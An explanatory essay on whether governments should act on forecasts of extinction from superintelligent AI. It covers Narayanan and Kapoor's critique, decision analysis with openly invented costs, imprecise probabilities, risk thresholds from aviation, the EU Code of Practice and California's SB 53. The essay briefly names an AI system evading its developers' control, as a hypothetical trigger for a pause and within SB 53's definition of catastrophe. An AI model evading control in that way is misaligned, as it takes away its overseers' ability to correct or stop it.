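Governments have to decide what to do about ASI long before anyone can check which forecasts of catastrophe were accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should leave these forecasts out of their decisions, because a government that limits people's freedom has to be able to explain why. If it banned the open release of powerful AI models, for example, the people who wanted to use them could reasonably ask where its estimate of the danger came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to people making the forecasts or to companies using them.

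### The case against using the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think that there are only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic and that none works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to justify a probability is to point to similar cases in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer uses, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. For superintelligence, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone could build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

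Another is to rely on a theory. Scientists can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. We have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament mostly didn't use quantitative models, and their answers varied enormously. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

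The last is to show a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never enters less than 1%. They calculate that reliably showing the other to be better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a lifetime without hurting their record.

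These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a chance below 1%, only about a thousand would be needed. A platform could run a test of that size, but a forecaster who did well on rare earthquakes and coups might still be wrong about ASI.

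Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to become an AI researcher or a forecaster. Scoring rules could also raise the estimates, though this effect isn't really a bias. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by entering the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. That average is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

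### Replies to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, using examples like whether people will land on Mars before 2050. The dispute is about whether governments should act on these probabilities.

The main argument for using such uncertain numbers is that a government's decisions imply probabilities even when it doesn't state them. Suppose a measure would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 2%. If officials state the number, other people can challenge it.

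Narayanan and Kapoor make an unstated estimate of their own when they claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident in that claim either. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought the same should hold if it is high.

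Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a reasonable political principle for deciding who should bear the consequences of a mistake, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

Another reader pointed out that the risk depends on what people do about it. If everyone expects governments to deflect any large asteroid, they will estimate a near-zero chance that one causes extinction, but governments still need to prepare to deflect asteroids. Scientists can solve this by calculating the risk with no human response. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A government therefore needs at least two estimates, one with the policy it is considering and one without it.

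### When does the disagreement change the decision?

In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%. A measure that halves the risk would reduce it by 0.06 percentage points on the sceptics' estimate and by 10 points on the concerned group's. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion (an invented figure), the measure is worth up to $60 billion to the sceptics and up to $10 trillion to the concerned group, about 170 times as much.

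This matters only for some measures. Suppose independent audits of AI companies would cost $10 billion and cut the risk by a fifth, while a long pause in AI development would cost $1 trillion and halve it. The audits are worth their cost if the risk is above 0.05%, so both groups should support them even if they agree on nothing else. The pause is worth its cost only if the risk is above 2%, so the groups would disagree about it. Even then, they need to settle only whether the risk is above 2%.

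People may also disagree about whether a measure would work. Suppose the pause has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by half, perhaps because a less careful country takes the lead. On average, it would cut the risk by only 10%. The audits would cut it by twice as much for a hundredth of the price, so they would be the better choice however high the risk was. For an expensive policy, a better estimate of its effects can be worth more than a better estimate of the danger.

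Decisions also depend on how much value people place on avoiding a catastrophe. Some people count the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which makes extinction so bad that even a tiny chance of it justifies almost any measure to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is to exist. If extinction is that bad, the difference between a risk of 0.12% and one of 20% hardly matters, and a small chance that a policy would backfire matters just as much.

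### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A government could use the whole range from 0.12% to 20% instead of choosing a number within it. Philosophers and statisticians call such a range an imprecise probability. The simplest rule is to adopt a measure if it is worthwhile at every probability in the range and reject it if it is worthwhile at none. In the original example, the audits qualify for adoption, but the rule doesn't settle whether to adopt the pause.

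This represents the evidence fairly, but a government still has to decide whether to pause. Planning for the worst case in the range favours the pause, but a government that acts only when the case is clear would not pause. It could also average the two groups' estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each group is to be right. If it gives the concerned group a one-in-six chance and the sceptics the rest, the average is about 3.4%, which is just high enough to make the pause a better choice than the audits.

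A full distribution gives more information than a range does. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the contest version of Froolow's essay, Bates's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, but he puts more emphasis on the distribution. However, someone has to choose the distribution's shape, usually with little evidence.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a way to show how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that between one and four of its sides have stars. If you had to give a probability of rolling a star, you might say one in three, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

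Lohn divides an expert's view into three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N, and probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, these are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/3. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration began with a probability of 25%. That could mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance, so that Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. It could also mean C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which gives a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. In the second case, the experts have almost no evidence either way, and a little more evidence against a catastrophe, raising N to 0.009, would lower their probability from 25% to 10%.

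Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would take little effort and could reveal what people disagree about. The sceptics and the concerned group could even have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it.

The calculations for combining experts are less convincing. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each view is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if the rest is evidence against a catastrophe. The second result is so low because each expert's doubts are counted as separate evidence, which in effect starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe. Extremising forecasts of rare events causes a similar error. Lohn acknowledges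 that the methods can give strange results, and that experts have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a simpler system, with one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. "Unlikely" means a probability of 0–33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Confidence in ASI forecasts would be low, because the evidence is poor and experts agree little.

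The likelihood terms wouldn't work well for AI catastrophe. The sceptics' 0.12% would be "exceptionally unlikely" and the concerned group's 20% would be "unlikely", so a minister might think they nearly agreed. It would be better to give the number with a statement of confidence. Low confidence doesn't make a risk smaller, but it means the estimate is more likely to change, which is a reason to prefer research and easily reversed policies.

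### Robust decision-making

In robust decision-making, analysts start with the policies, test each one against many possible futures, look for conditions in which it does badly, and then try to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

The table uses the invented costs from the earlier example but leaves out the chance that the pause backfires. Each amount is the cost of the policy plus the expected damage from a catastrophe. "Greatest regret" is the largest amount by which a policy could turn out worse than the best alternative.

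| Policy | Total cost if the risk is 0.12% | Total cost if the risk is 20% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $120 billion | $20 trillion | $9 trillion |
| Audits | $106 billion | $16.01 trillion | $5.01 trillion |
| Pause | $1.06 trillion | $11 trillion | $0.95 trillion |

The audits are the only policy that beats doing nothing at both levels of risk, so they pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But the pause has by far the smallest regret, because spending $1 trillion unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake than accepting a 16% chance of catastrophe. So people who agree that a policy should be robust can still disagree about which to choose.

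A government could also start with the audits and decide in advance what would trigger a pause, such as an AI system evading its developers' control. This would avoid pausing too early, but it would work only if the warning came in time.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a particular harm may be. In one of the best-known examples, American and European rules for large aircraft limit the expected rate of any failure that would be catastrophic to about once in a billion flight hours.

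Regulators based this limit on experience. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted such failures to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in a hundred ways, and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

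One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to complete a billion hours, so manufacturers calculate the risk from the failure rates of components, often with fault trees. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, whatever its probability. Touzet and colleagues found this combination of probabilities and absolute requirements in all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance. They argue that AI needs both, but that developers don't yet understand how their systems work well enough to give strong guarantees.

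AI has no equivalent of component failure rates either. Jackson and colleagues point out that the methods used for aircraft and reactors assume that engineers can list the main ways a system might fail.

Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on the risk limit it is compared with. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016% a year and the concerned group's 20% is about 0.3% a year. If the limit were 0.1% a year, the two groups would disagree about whether AI development met it. If the limit were one in a million a year, even the sceptics' estimate would be about 16 times the limit. Society may well accept a higher risk from AI in return for its benefits, but people would then be arguing about the limit rather than the forecast.

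If the limit falls within the range of estimates, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design is safe enough. Under a similar rule, a company could not build an ASI unless it showed that the ASI met the limit. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, the government would have to show that the risk was too high, so the company could go ahead on the same evidence.

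Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

### What the rules require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar structure. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, if companies sign its safety chapter, they model each major risk, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with risk tiers they have set in advance. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the code's Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" and an explanation of how they guide the company's decisions. The companies choose their own limits, whereas in aviation the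 regulator sets them.

Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, so a company could use a Bayesian network, a fault tree or something else.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full assessment before a company puts a model on the market. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give this estimate as a probability distribution and may consider surveys and aggregate forecasts.

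This gives prediction platforms and expert panels a direct use in regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept this use, since they think forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy. Milestones occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record. However, a forecast that a model will reach a tier in 2028 doesn't estimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is less demanding. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models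 internally, normally every three months.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, but doesn't attach a probability to those words or prescribe a method for assessing the risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency, and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that published a probability would therefore have good reason to record how it arrived at the number.

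SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for harm than most forecasts of ASI risk do. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, if it involves certain kinds of AI behaviour, such as evading human control. The LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters both thought a broadly similar disaster more likely than not by 2050. Legislators can therefore justify rules for disasters of this size without resolving the dispute about extinction.
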